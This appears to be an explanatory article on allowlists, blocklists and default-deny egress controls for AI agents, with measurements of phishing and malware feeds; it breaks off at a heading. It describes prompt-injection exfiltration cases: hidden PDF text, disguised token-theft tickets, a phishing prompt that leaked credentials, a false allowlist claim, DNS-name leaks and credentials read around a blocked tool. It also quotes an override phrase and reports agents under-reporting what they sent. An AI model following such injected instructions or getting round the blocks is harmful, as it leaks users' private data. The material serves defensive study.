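# Allowlists and blocklists for where AI agents may send data: email recipients and API endpoints

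## What does it mean to control where an agent may send data?

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that can take actions such as searching files, running code, sending email and calling other services over the internet. It can therefore send private data to the wrong party. To reduce this risk, people who run agents have borrowed an old precaution from network security. They keep a list of destinations, and software checks each outgoing message against it before anything is sent. The list can be an allowlist, in which case data may go only to the destinations on it, or a blocklist, in which case data may go anywhere except those destinations.

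### How an agent sends

A language model only produces text, so it cannot send data by itself. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), a joint test by the Singapore and Korean AI safety institutes, describes a common loop in which the model reasons about its next step, calls a tool, reads the result and reasons again. A tool is an ordinary function that a developer has described to the model. To call it, the model writes a short structured message with the function's name and arguments, and the program around the model reads that message and runs the function. That program can inspect the arguments and refuse the call before anything leaves the machine.

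The email tool in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) takes a recipient, a subject and a message. The one in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) takes several recipients and adds attachments, CC and BCC, so an address can appear in more than one field. A web request has a URL, which includes a host name and a path on that host, and may also have headers and a body. Any of these parts, including the URL, can carry private data.

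A destination is whatever party or service receives the data: an email recipient, a host name, or one endpoint on a host (a single function of a web service, with its own path). Tools can send data to a destination even when sending is not their obvious purpose. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that loading an image, or offering the user a link to click, can carry stolen information just as well as a call to an API, the interface through which programs use a web service. His running notes, *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, include an attack on Notion's agents that used web search to send data out. A PDF contained instructions in hidden white text for the agent to join client names and revenue figures into one string, put the string into a URL and search for it. The attack was possible because the search tool accepted URLs as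 well as search terms.

Suppose an AI assistant at a small firm reads its user's mailbox, drafts replies, sends them when told to, and updates a customer database through an API. The user asks it to summarize the new mail. One message, apparently from a supplier's legal department, tells the assistant to forward the signed contract to an outside address for archiving. The contract is in the mailbox, the message gives the address, and the assistant has a tool that sends email.

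### Three ways data goes to the wrong place

Anthropic's engineering account *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the risks of agents by whether they start with an outside attacker, the user, or the model.

The contract email is an attack from outside called prompt injection, in which someone places text in what an agent reads so that the agent follows their instructions. Willison named it after SQL injection, an older attack on databases that also depends on mixing trusted and untrusted text. A model receives the user's request, the email and any web page the agent opens as one sequence of tokens, the units of text it processes, and cannot reliably tell which parts carry the user's authority. The attacker usually wants exfiltration, the movement of private data to someone not entitled to it.

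Crude injections are easy to recognize. *AttriGuard* (2026) gives a textbook example, an email telling the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and forward the user's passport number to a stranger. Other injections look like routine work. In a test case from *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026), a document contains a "workflow handoff" note saying the task is complete only once the recipient has the reply, and the agent emails a draft that the user wanted to keep local. In *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, Willison retells a case from Zenity Labs in which a support ticket asked a coding agent to look for a "rotten apple" in the code, a long string beginning with "eyJ", and to check it at a certain web address. Strings that begin that way are access tokens, but the request never used a word such as "key" or "token"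 that might have led the model to refuse.

Data has to go somewhere, however well an attacker disguises the reason for sending it. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), the injections that redirect email or leak a calendar try to send data to an email address, and those that leak files try to send it to a URL or file path. An allowlist or blocklist can check the destination without judging the reason given for sending.

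The second source is a user who is deceived or careless. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher sent an employee an ordinary-looking request to run a ready-made prompt in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among routine setup steps, the prompt asked the agent to read the file holding the user's cloud credentials, encode the contents and post them to an outside endpoint. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Nothing in the conversation looked out of place, since the instruction came from the user. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

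Agents can also send data to the wrong recipient by mistake. Baek and colleagues gave three agents 12 routine office and support tasks with no attacker present. Only 15.0% to 58.3% of runs met every criterion for both correctness and safe data handling, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the institute running the test. In several runs of one onboarding task, the agent guessed a new employee's email address instead of looking it up. The correct domain was angsanacapital.com, but the agents wrote to angsana.com six times and to angsana.capital and angbanacapital.com once each. Any of these wrong domains could belong to someone else. A format check would not catch these errors, but a list of known recipients would. The email tool in *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026), for example, rejected a call that had people's names in place of addresses, but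 a well-formed invented address would pass.

Such lists can't stop an agent from sending the wrong information to a permitted recipient. In another of the institutes' tasks, the assistant has to send a meeting summary to five people, two of them at a partner company, and a separate note to the other three about possibly suing that partner. All five addresses belong on any sensible allowlist, so the list would not stop the assistant from sending the note to all five and revealing the possible lawsuit to the partner.

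A Korean journalist describes a milder case in OhmyNews' *“당신 이메일, 외부에 넘겼다” AI 정보 유출의 피해자가 됐다*. He had asked Claude Code to find research papers, and it put his email address into its queries to outside paper-search services. The agent told him this had happened once, but his logs contained about 40 such calls. Two of the services, OpenAlex and Crossref, do not require an address. An allowlist for that job would probably have included them because they were reasonable places to look for papers, and a list of permitted destinations does not restrict what data the agent sends to them.

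### The lethal trifecta

Willison describes an agent as open to data theft when it combines three capabilities, which he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker who can get such an agent to read their text can tell it to fetch the private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents this attack.

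The office assistant has all three, and two of them are hard to give up. It has to read private mail to manage a mailbox, and it cannot avoid untrusted content because anyone who knows the address can write to it. But its outward channel can be limited, because it only needs to reach colleagues, customers and one database. Willison wrote in June 2026 that this channel is by far the easiest of the three to restrict without making the system much less useful. He was discussing Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outbound requests with fixed rules rather than an AI model.

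Restricting destinations also helps when the full trifecta is not present. When the employee pasted in the researcher's prompt, the agent itself read no untrusted web page or email, and the invented addresses involved no attacker. In both cases, private data and an open outward channel were enough. A destination list covers these cases because it checks the address at the point of sending, regardless of where the address came from.

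Controlling where an agent may send data does not prevent damage that can be done without sending data to a forbidden destination. OpenAI warns in its description of Lockdown Mode that injected text may still reach ChatGPT and distort its answers. Similarly, text in an email could lead the office assistant to write a false bank account number into the customer database. A list of destinations would not block this, because the database is permitted.

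### Allowlist, blocklist and default deny

Suppose the firm could use either an allowlist of its own domain and those of its customers and suppliers, or a blocklist of domains known for fraud. The address in the contract email is new and appears on neither list. The software would refuse to send the contract if it used the allowlist, but would send it if it used the blocklist. Refusing whatever isn't explicitly permitted is called default deny. Security engineers tend to favour it because an attacker can always pick an address that no blocklist yet contains.

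A list of allowed or blocked destinations is separate from the rule for handling destinations that are not on it, and official definitions do not always include both. In the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the *allowlist* entry defines the term only as "a documented list of specific elements that are allowed, per policy decision", and the blocklist entry replaces "allowed" with "blocked". An older definition in the same glossary, from the US Committee on National Security Systems, includes the rule, describing whitelisting as a policy of "default deny all or allow by exception". NIST's catalogue of security controls has a similar rule for inbound and outbound network traffic, which myctrl.tools reproduces in *Deny By Default — Allow By Exception*. As a middle course, software can refer each unlisted destination to a person for a decision.

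Older documents call allowlists "whitelists" and blocklists "blacklists". In May 2020, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre replaced the older terms with "allow list" and "deny list" after a customer's request, to avoid linking white with good and black with bad (The Register, 2020). NIST now lists the older terms as historical names. "Denylist" and "blocklist" mean the same thing.

### Where the check can sit

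The firm could write its rule against emailing anyone outside the list into the prompt, the text that tells the model how to behave. This is easy, and the model will usually comply, but the model applying the rule has also just read the attacker's email. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested how well models respect the limits of what a user has asked for. They gave an assistant a tool for sending email and a user request that authorised only reading and summarising. Some of the incoming emails included a clause claiming authority, for instance that company policy had already authorised the assistant to send acknowledgements. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, replied to 54.0% of those emails and to 49.8% of matching emails without such a claim. A version trained to resist prompt injection replied to 88.2% and 85.1% respectively,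 although neither model sent anything when tested on 4,300 injections of a more conventional kind. Classifiers that screened the emails for signs of attack could barely distinguish those with the claim from those without it.

An agent can also lose a written rule without an attacker being involved. *Lost in Context Compaction* examines systems that lose side constraints when they condense a long conversation. In its inbox experiment, the constraint is the user's instruction to wait for approval before deleting mail, and no separate control on the deletion tool enforces it.

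Newer models resist attacks much better. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. According to Willison, a test Anthropic commissioned in July 2026 found no successes in 720 attempts against three later models running in Claude Code's auto mode, which decides by itself which actions are safe enough to go ahead. He wants independent confirmation. Low success rates for prepared attacks also may not hold when attackers can adapt. Against Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email assistant, under 1% of fixed attacks succeeded, but the rate rose to 96.7% once the attacker could adapt the false context. Anthropic says that defences inside the model influence what an agent tends to do but don't change what it is able to do.

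Asking a person to approve every send is a weak substitute for an allowlist or blocklist. Anthropic's users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts. Willison cites a study of 1,053 paid testers in which only 13.6% refused a plainly dangerous command mixed in with ordinary ones.

The check can instead sit in the code around the tool. When the assistant calls its email function, the code looks up every address in the recipient, CC and BCC fields and refuses the call if any is missing from the allowlist. The lookup gives the same result even if the contract email has completely convinced the model. This code receives the arguments in a meaningful form, which makes it the natural place to check email recipients. But according to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, it can't monitor what happens once a tool starts another program.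 An agent that can run commands could write a short script that contacts a server directly, without calling the email function. In a similar case involving Google's Antigravity coding tool, the file-reading tools refused to open a file of credentials, and the agent read it through the command line.

An egress proxy blocks that route. It is a program outside the agent's sandbox (the closed environment in which the agent's code runs), and all outgoing traffic must pass through it, whichever process started the connection. In the case of the phished employee, Anthropic concludes that only such controls, together with limits on which files the agent can read, would have worked, because they stop the transfer regardless of anyone's intent. However, a proxy that checks only host names cannot distinguish an email to a colleague from an email to a thief when both go through the firm's mail provider.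 The office assistant therefore needs its recipient list in the email tool and its host list at the proxy.

Both checks protect against a misled model only if the agent cannot change them. NVIDIA notes that coding agents often keep their allowlists and denylists in settings files in the folder where they work. It recommends blocking the agent from writing to those files even when the user approves the change, so that only a person editing them by hand can add an entry.

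## Why is an allowlist stronger than a blocklist?

An allowlist would have stopped the contract email, but a blocklist would not have, because the attacker's address was new. Set notation shows why this holds for any new address and what must be true for the allowlist to work.

### The argument with sets

Let A be the allowlist, B the blocklist, and R the set of destinations an attacker can read, such as mailboxes they can open and servers whose incoming requests they can see. An attacker can tell the agent to send data anywhere, but benefits only if the data reaches a destination in R.

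With an allowlist, the software passes a message only if its destination is in A, so a leak to the attacker needs a destination that is in both A and R. If there is none (A ∩ R = ∅), the attacker receives nothing, even if the injected text has completely deceived the model. With a blocklist, the software passes every message whose destination is not in B, so a leak needs only one member of R to be missing from B. The firm is safe only if B contains all of R (R ⊆ B).

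The firm can check the condition for the allowlist by reviewing who can read what arrives at each entry, but it can't check the condition for the blocklist, because that would require a complete list of the attacker's destinations. The attacker can also add to R at will by registering a domain or opening a free mailbox. B is finite, and someone has to learn of a bad destination before adding it, so the attacker can always register a domain that B lacks. The firm could block every future domain with a wildcard entry that matches everything, but it would then have to list the exceptions, and that list would be an allowlist.

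Registering a new domain doesn't help an attacker get past an allowlist, because nobody has added that domain to the list. The attacker has to use a destination the firm has already listed, or persuade the firm to add a new one. They could compromise a listed destination (by breaking into a supplier's mailbox, for example), acquire one (by buying a domain that a former supplier let lapse), or share one (by opening an account on a service that many customers use under the same host name). All of these happen, but they take more effort than registering a domain.

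The argument also covers mistakes, if R stands for the destinations of anyone not entitled to the data. In the test by Baek and colleagues, agents guessed addresses. A blocklist would probably have missed these because it lists destinations known for abuse, and a stranger's ordinary company domain has no record of abuse. An allowlist can refuse such addresses without that record.

### What 99% coverage is worth

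Suppose the firm's blocklist holds all 10,000 hosts that one attacker controls. The attacker then registers one more domain, so the list covers 99.99% of the attacker's hosts. The attacker puts the new domain in the injected email, and the agent sends the contract there. If the firm blocks that domain the next day, the attacker can register another.

If the firm instead has an allowlist of 12 hosts, say its mail provider, its customer database and ten services run by suppliers, the software refuses to connect to the new domain because it isn't on the list. The software would also refuse 10,000 more domains if the attacker registered them.

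A blocklist with 99% coverage may have a close to zero chance of stopping a leak, because the attacker chooses the destination. The attacker knows which of their domains are new and can often check a public blocklist before using one. Coverage would equal the chance of a block if the destination were drawn at random from R. The coverage researchers measure for real blocklists is also an average over hosts, so it doesn't give the chance of blocking the host an attacker picks.

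Even an attacker who cannot see the blocklist and reuses old hosts at random can succeed by trying repeatedly, because only one attempt has to get through to leak the contract. If each attempt goes to a different host with an independent 99% chance of being on the blocklist, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. After 300 attempts, it is about 95%.

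The percentage of bad actions a control catches is more informative when nobody is trying to evade the control. Anthropic reports that the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode catches roughly 83% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user asked for. An agent that oversteps by accident isn't searching for the 17% that the classifier misses. But Anthropic also says that more capable models are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions nobody thought to write down. An agent trying to share a large file may find one file-sharing site blocked and try the next. A blocklist can therefore do worse than its coverage suggests even without an attacker.

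### Anthropic's phishing exercise

In a February 2026 exercise, a phished employee's prompt led Claude Code to send cloud credentials to an outside endpoint of the researcher's choosing in 24 of 25 runs. An allowlist would have stopped the transfer unless someone had approved that endpoint beforehand, while a blocklist would have worked only if the endpoint was already on it.

Anthropic concluded that only limits in the agent's environment work in such a case. It describes these limits as a deterministic boundary, one that produces the same result every time, for the cases that probabilistic defences miss.

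But being deterministic is not enough. A blocklist lookup is as deterministic as an allowlist lookup, and neither depends on intent, yet a blocklist would have wrongly allowed a new endpoint in all 25 runs.

The exercise repeated one prompt that had fooled one employee, so 24 out of 25 does not measure how often phishing works on coding agents. Anthropic also doesn't report comparable runs with the endpoint blocked. It bases its conclusion on how the control works, which is reasonable because the rule refuses a connection before any data leaves.

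### Which mistakes people notice

Any list will sometimes be missing an entry, but people are more likely to notice the omission on an allowlist than on a blocklist. Suppose the firm takes on a new customer and nobody adds the customer's domain to the allowlist. The assistant's first email to the customer fails, the user complains, and someone adds the domain that afternoon. With a blocklist that is missing a new fraud domain, the contract goes out, the software records a successful send, and the user gets the summary they asked for, so nobody has a reason to complain. Anthropic warns that once a poisoned tool result has steered an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised API call, with nothing to find afterwards.

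With surplus entries the positions are reversed. An allowlist that contains a destination it shouldn't can leak silently, and a blocklist that contains a legitimate customer stops work and produces a complaint. So an allowlist has silent errors too. But someone usually has to add the bad entry, which leaves a record and a person to ask about it. A blocklist develops its silent errors when nobody does anything at all, simply because attackers keep registering domains. (A neglected allowlist can decay quietly in one way, when a listed domain changes hands.)

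Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made this comparison of errors in a 1975 tutorial on protecting information in shared computers. They called the principle "fail-safe defaults" and credited it to E. Glaser, who had suggested it in 1965. They wrote that the default should be no access, and that the protection scheme should identify the conditions under which access is permitted. They argued that designers of a large system will give some objects too little thought, and that it is safer if those objects end up closed. They added that a faulty mechanism tends to refuse access if it works by granting permission explicitly, which people notice quickly, but tends to allow access if it works by excluding explicitly, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

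They were writing about who may read stored files, but their reasoning also applies to outgoing data. They point out that preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, which is hard to prove because one has to show that every possible threat has been anticipated. A blocklist leaves the firm with that open-ended task, while an allowlist replaces part of it with the finite task of examining 12 hosts.

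### From firewalls to the current standard

Network administrators learned the weakness of blocklists through years of practice. In *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, Marcus Ranum (2005) describes how early administrators connected their networks to the internet, turned off a few incoming services they knew were dangerous, and allowed everything else. He calls this "default permit" and ranks it as the worst idea in the field. Whenever someone found a hole in a service that was still open, administrators had to decide whether to close it, ideally before an attacker used the hole.

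His runner-up is "enumerating badness", the habit of listing everything known to be harmful. He says this made sense when there were about 15 well-known ways to break into a network. By the time he wrote, a typical antivirus package recognised more than 75,000 viruses, while he had about 30 legitimate programs on his own machine. Listing those 30 and blocking everything else would be far less work. When a client wanted to divert known attacks on its online banking site, he persuaded them to instead divert every request that did not match a complete list of correctly formed URLs. He reports that the site "withstood the test of time quite well".

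Ranum relies mainly on the size of the two lists, and his numbers are as much rhetorical as statistical. The set argument doesn't need them, because even if the internet contained only one malicious host today, an attacker who saw it on a blocklist could set up a second. The number of malicious hosts makes a blocklist tedious to maintain, but a blocklist fails against a determined attacker because the attacker controls what needs to be on it.

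He also describes a use for what an allowlist refuses. In 1994 he wrote a firewall with a routine for analysing its logs. The first version searched for known signs of trouble. The second discarded entries he knew to be uninteresting and showed the administrator the rest, which included conditions he would never have thought to search for. The office firm could review its refused sends the same way. With a good list there should be few, each involving either a customer missing from the list or an attempt to send data somewhere it shouldn't go. A blocklist produces no comparable record, because a send to an unknown fraud domain looks like any other successful send.

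NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue from which US federal agencies select their safeguards, includes default deny as a control: "Deny network communications traffic by default and allow network communications traffic by exception". The accompanying discussion says that only essential and approved connections should get through. NIST's list of changes for the August 2025 revision did not include this control.

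The rule predates AI agents. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2025) is a project to adapt the catalogue to AI, with separate guidance planned for single agents and multi-agent systems. NIST renamed the project in October 2026, after an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in federal use. At that time, the project page offered a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI but no finished guidance for agents, so the general rule is the one to follow for now. NVIDIA's security team takes the same position for coding agents, and its mandatory controls include blocking network access except to known-good locations.

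### When the guarantee holds

The set argument assumes that the software checks every route by which data can leave. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of "complete mediation" likewise requires a check on every access to every object. As the previous section described, an allowlist in the email tool does not stop a script that opens its own connection.

Name lookups are a less obvious way for data to leak. Before a program connects to a host, it looks up the host's numerical address through a name server. If the agent looks up a name such as "salary-52000.attacker.example", the query can reach a name server that the attacker runs, and the name itself contains the data. A proxy that checks only connections would miss the query. NVIDIA recommends limiting lookups to designated trusted resolvers, the servers that answer such queries. This prevents the leak only if the resolver also blocks names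 outside the allowlist, since an ordinary resolver would forward the query to the attacker's server.

A laptop connected to the firm's network can provide another route if it also reaches outside resources over a separate connection. NIST calls this split tunnelling and warns that it can make exfiltration easier. It also recommends keeping the number of external connections small, which makes traffic easier to monitor, and running exfiltration tests regularly. For the office assistant, the firm could try to send a dummy file to an unlisted destination by every means the agent has: email, a web request, a script and a name lookup. If any part of the file arrives, the firm has missed a route.

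The check must also use the actual list rather than the model's interpretation of it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, built a concert-ticket assistant with a tool for fetching web addresses. In one version, the system prompt contained an allowlist and told the model to refuse any other address. They then planted a customer review falsely claiming that the allowlist now included an internal page of user records. When an ordinary user asked what people thought of a concert, Llama 3.3 70B fetched the page and repeated names and phone numbers in 10 of 10 trials. The other six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, never did.

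The attacker enlarged the allowed set A by writing a sentence. Llama had followed the attack in 6 of 10 trials without the allowlist in its prompt, but that version used different attack text, so the comparison does not show that the list made the model more vulnerable. The ten trials also ran in a single conversation, so they are not independent. The forbidden page was inside the application's own network, so the test covered reaching an internal address, not sending data to an outside recipient. It does show that a model can accept a false change to its allowlist. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that the application decide which address to contact, backed by network rules that deny by default.

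The other assumption is that the attacker can't read data sent to any entry in A, which is hard to guarantee. Suppose, for illustration, that each listed host has an independent 1% chance of being readable by some attacker, through a break-in or a shared account. With 12 hosts, the chance that at least one is readable is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. With 120 hosts, it is about 70%. The attacker would still have to find a readable host and use it, but each added entry weakens the list, which is a good reason to keep it short.

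Shared services are the most difficult allowlist entries, because an attacker may need only their own account on the service to receive data. For example, data left one of Anthropic's products through the company's own API, which the allowlist had to permit. Saltzer and Schroeder had warned that any mechanism shared between users could let information pass between them.

### The objection from open-ended work

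One objection to allowlists is that nobody can list in advance every destination an agent will need. An assistant that researches suppliers, for example, may have to visit sites that neither it nor its user has heard of. Executives raised the same objection with Ranum, telling him that their networks were too complicated for anyone to know all the applications on them. He asked how someone could be a chief technology officer with no idea what their technology was doing. His reply is fair for a bank's web server, whose owners can find out what it needs, but less convincing for an agent that has to discover new sources, because its owners could not name those sources in advance however well they understood their systems.

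An allowlist can block destinations that the agent legitimately needs, and people must spend time adding them. This makes it less convenient but not weaker, because its strength depends on whether it includes any harmful destinations. If the agent needs many destinations that are hard to predict, an allowlist will interrupt more of its work and take longer to maintain. But that doesn't add an attacker's new domain to the allowlist or help a blocklist cover more harmful destinations. A firm may reasonably choose a blocklist for an agent that browses the open web, because an allowlist would stop most of its work, but the firm should accept that a blocklist gives weaker protection.

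NVIDIA concedes that universal lists are hard to define because people give agents so many different jobs. It suggests permitting the operations an agent is known to need, denying the rest by default, and having a user approve each exception every time it occurs, so that one approval does not permanently open a connection. NVIDIA expects these exceptions to be infrequent. If they are frequent, users will start approving them without looking, and the list is probably missing entries that the work requires.

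An inconvenient allowlist can end up weaker, because a user who meets ten refusals a day may ask for a wildcard entry or switch the check off. But data from Anthropic suggests that denying access by default can also reduce interruptions. When the company gave Claude Code a sandbox that let it write freely inside its workspace but denied network access by default, permission prompts fell by 84%. The earlier design asked before every write, command and network connection, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the network rule. It does show that a firm boundary can save users from approving each step inside it.

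The office firm's mail assistant needs to send data to only a small, slowly changing set of destinations: colleagues, customers, suppliers and one database. The firm's supplier research needs a much larger set. If one agent does both jobs, the firm must either block the research or expose the mailbox. It could instead give the research to a second agent with open web access and no private files, and keep the short allowlist on the agent that reads the mail.

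## How are blocklists maintained, and how much do they miss?

A firm that chooses a blocklist for its supplier-research agent usually subscribes to feeds, which are lists of malicious hosts that other organisations compile and update, rather than finding the hosts itself. It loads the entries into its egress proxy or mail server. The protection depends on how soon malicious hosts are added to a feed and how many are never added.

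### The life of an entry

An attacker who puts a fake login page online can use it until a firm's software blocks it. Before that can happen, someone has to notice the page and report it, a feed operator has to verify the report and publish an entry, and the software has to fetch the update.

Blocklist operators learn of new phishing pages from people who receive the emails advertising them, and from programs that scan spam, web traffic and server configurations. Whether a page gets listed depends a good deal on who receives the report. In *PhishTime*, Oest, Safaei and colleagues (2020) built 2,862 harmless phishing sites imitating PayPal, with the company's permission, and recorded when the blocklists in major browsers picked them up. Google's blocklist, which Chrome, Safari and Firefox use, eventually included 98.1% of the sites that the researchers reported only to the Anti-Phishing Working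 Group, an industry body that pools such reports, but only 16.2% of those they reported only to PayPal. Part of the shortfall came from a fault in PayPal's detection system, which the company fixed after hearing of it.

Verification takes time because a wrong entry blocks a legitimate site. Usually a program visits the page and looks for phishing content. PhishTank, a public service run by Cisco's security group, has its users vote instead. According to PhishTank's *Stats › January 2009* (2009), users submitted 37,909 suspected pages that month, confirmed 8,666 as phishing and rejected 769. About three quarters received no verdict. Many pages were already offline when someone submitted them, and users cannot vote on an offline page. Another weakness is that anyone can vote, including attackers. Virus Bulletin's *How wise are crowds when assessing phishing websites?* (2008) examined reports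 on 176,366 PhishTank submissions and concluded that the system was open to manipulation.

Operators then publish the entry, many of them in STIX, which *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) calls the de facto standard format for such data. Subscribers download updates at intervals and use their old copy in between. In *PhishTime*, Firefox blocked sites about 10 minutes later than Chrome did, probably because the two browsers store Google's list differently, though both use it.

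Entries should eventually come off a blocklist, since domains change hands and owners clean up hacked sites. Some operators give every entry a fixed lifetime. *PhishTime* replaced all its test pages with error messages and found that the earliest removal from a blocklist came 29 days after it had first reported the page.

### Which lists bear on exfiltration

Phishing feeds list pages that trick people into entering passwords or card numbers. Malware feeds list hosts that distribute malicious programs or send them commands, and some also list dropzones, the servers where those programs deposit stolen data. Dropzones are the closest match to the server an attacker would have an agent contact.

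Other lists name services by what they do, whether or not anyone has caught an attacker using them:

- A request-capture service gives anyone a web address and shows them every request that arrives there. Developers use it for testing. An attacker can put such an address in an injected email and read whatever the agent sends.
- A paste service publishes any text that someone submits, so an agent can post a stolen file there for the attacker to collect.
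- A tunnelling service gives a public address to a program running on a private computer, which lets an attacker receive data on a laptop without renting a server.
- A disposable mail service hands out temporary inboxes, usually without asking who wants one.

A curator can list a service of this kind as soon as it exists, before anyone has used it in an attack. The entry covers the whole domain, so an attacker can't get around it by opening a new account. But the attacker can run similar software on their own domain, and the firm's developers may need the blocked service.

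A firm can also refuse every domain registered within, say, the past 30 days. This stops attackers who use a domain soon after registering it, even if nobody has reported it, but not those who wait, buy an old domain or break into an existing website. In *Paint it Black*, Kührer, Rossow and Holz (2014) looked up the history of domains on three lists of malware servers. For 58.6% of the domains, records of name lookups went back an average of 334 days before the listing. They thought most of these domains had probably been harmless at first.

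An age rule also blocks many domains that have no record of being harmful or harmless. *Scam Pandemic* identified 467,323 registrations of domains related to COVID-19 in the first four months of 2020. Phishing blocklists contained 0.22% of them, and a curated list of harmless domains contained 0.16%. The paper concludes that phishing was a small part of the malicious activity around these domains. More than 99% of the domains were on neither list, so a firm would have needed something other than a verified record to decide whether to block or permit them.

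### How long does listing take?

*An Empirical Analysis of Phishing Blacklists* (Sheng et al., 2009) tested eight anti-phishing browser toolbars on 191 phishing pages that were less than 30 minutes old. At first, most of the toolbars' blocklists caught under 20% of the pages. Twelve hours later, the lists included 47% to 83% of them. By then many entries were of little use, because 63% of the phishing campaigns had lasted less than two hours.

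Browser blocklists were much faster ten years later, at least for simple pages. In the *PhishTime* tests, Google's list caught most simple pages within an hour of the report, but it did worse on pages that used real attackers' tricks for hiding from automated checks.

| Test page | Google | Microsoft | Opera | Google's typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 92.9% | 93.2% | 60.5% | 56 minutes |
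| Reached through a bit.ly short link | 86.1% | 88.0% | 59.3% | 2 hours 58 minutes |
| Hidden until the visitor solves a CAPTCHA | 0% | 42.6% | 0% | never listed |
| Hidden until the visitor moves the mouse | 0% | 0% | 0% | never listed |

These results are for desktop browsers. On phones, Chrome and Safari blocked only 57.8% of the plain pages, although they also use Google's list. A firm that subscribes to a good feed should therefore check what its own software blocks.

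Reports with more evidence got more pages listed. Google listed 20.4% of one set of test pages when the researchers sent only the address, and 90.7% when they used a reporting tool that can attach evidence such as a screenshot. However, the median delay was over 10 hours with the tool, compared with 38 minutes when they sent only the address.

*PhishTime* counts delays from when the researchers reported their own pages, which criminals do not do. Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured real attacks on customers of a large financial company in *Sunrise to Sunset*. Many phishing pages load images from the website they imitate, or send the victim there afterwards, so the company's logs show who visited the fake page and when. Over a year, the researchers matched these logs to 404,628 phishing addresses.

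On average, an attack appeared in a phishing feed nearly nine hours after its first victim arrived, and 63% of victims had visited by then. Browser warnings took another seven hours to reach their full effect. The last victim came about 21 hours after the first. Most of the delay in real attacks therefore came before anyone had listed the page, and the 56-minute figure leaves out that period.

The nine-hour average is probably too low for phishing in general. The researchers could recognise a phishing host only if it appeared in a feed, so the average leaves out attacks that nobody reported. They also looked only at the week before and the week after each host appeared, which cuts the longest cases short. The largest campaign they found ran for 259 days from a hacked website.

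### How many hosts do the lists miss?

Kührer, Rossow and Holz measured how complete malware blocklists were by checking them against malicious domains collected independently of the lists. They ran more than 300,000 malware samples in a closed environment, recorded the servers the samples contacted, and picked out the domains belonging to 13 well-known malware families. They then looked for those domains on 15 public blocklists and four run by antivirus companies.

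For eight of the 13 families, the 15 public lists together contained less than 20% of the domains. They had only 1.2% of the 417 domains for Sality, a family known since 2003. The public lists did well only where someone had focused on a particular family. For example, they contained 89.3% of the domains for Citadel, which Microsoft had acted against in 2013. The antivirus companies' combined lists were far better, with at least 70% of the domains for every family and over 90% for seven of them.

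The public lists were also slow to add domains. On one list, more than half of the entries that Kührer and colleagues could check were added over a month after the domain appeared in their malware tests. A more specialised group of lists added about 80% within a week.

Some malware computes new domain names from the date, so its makers can register each name only when they need it. Defenders who work out the formula can compute the same names and block them in advance, and one antivirus company did this for most of the malware families that the researchers tested. Blocklists can rarely stay ahead of attackers in this way. It works only when the attacker follows a formula, and an attacker who makes up an address for a single injected email doesn't need a formula.

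*Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of malicious IP addresses, the numerical addresses of machines, over nearly eight months and grouped the feeds by type of threat. Among feeds for malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers), spam and software exploits, over 97% of the addresses appeared in only one feed of their category. A firm that combines feeds to fill the gaps therefore gains many new entries with each one, but the small overlap also suggests that any single feed lists only a small share of malicious addresses.

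Expensive feeds show the same pattern. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading commercial feeds, in a market where the top vendors charge roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. The entries the feeds had in common made up 13% of the smaller feed and 1.3% of the larger. Even for 22 groups of attackers that both vendors claimed to track, only 2.5% to 4.0% of entries appeared in both feeds. When both vendors listed the same entry, one was on average more than a month behind the other, although this average is based on only 44 shared entries.

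The overlap between two feeds can give a rough estimate of their coverage. If they find malicious hosts independently, the share of feed A that is also in feed B should be about the same as the share of all malicious hosts that is in feed B. By this reasoning, the larger commercial feed covered about 13% of malicious hosts and the smaller about 1.3%, so a firm that bought both would cover about 14% (1 − 0.87 × 0.987). This estimate is probably too low, because each vendor sees mainly its own customers' networks, which would reduce the overlap. The entries also include fingerprints of malicious files, which are no use for checking destinations. Still, the estimate would have to be far too low for the actual coverage to be good.

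Sharing reports more widely adds domains that established systems have missed, especially when a group of people is looking for a new theme. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman and Le Pochat (2022) studied a blocklist from a large threat-sharing community. Existing abuse-detection systems had already flagged 58.4% of its domains at the time of listing, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19, which was then a new theme.

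Most of these measurements are at least six years old, and operators may have become faster since. But the causes of the gaps remain. Someone has to see a host before listing it, and each operator sees a different part of the internet.

### Wrong and outdated entries

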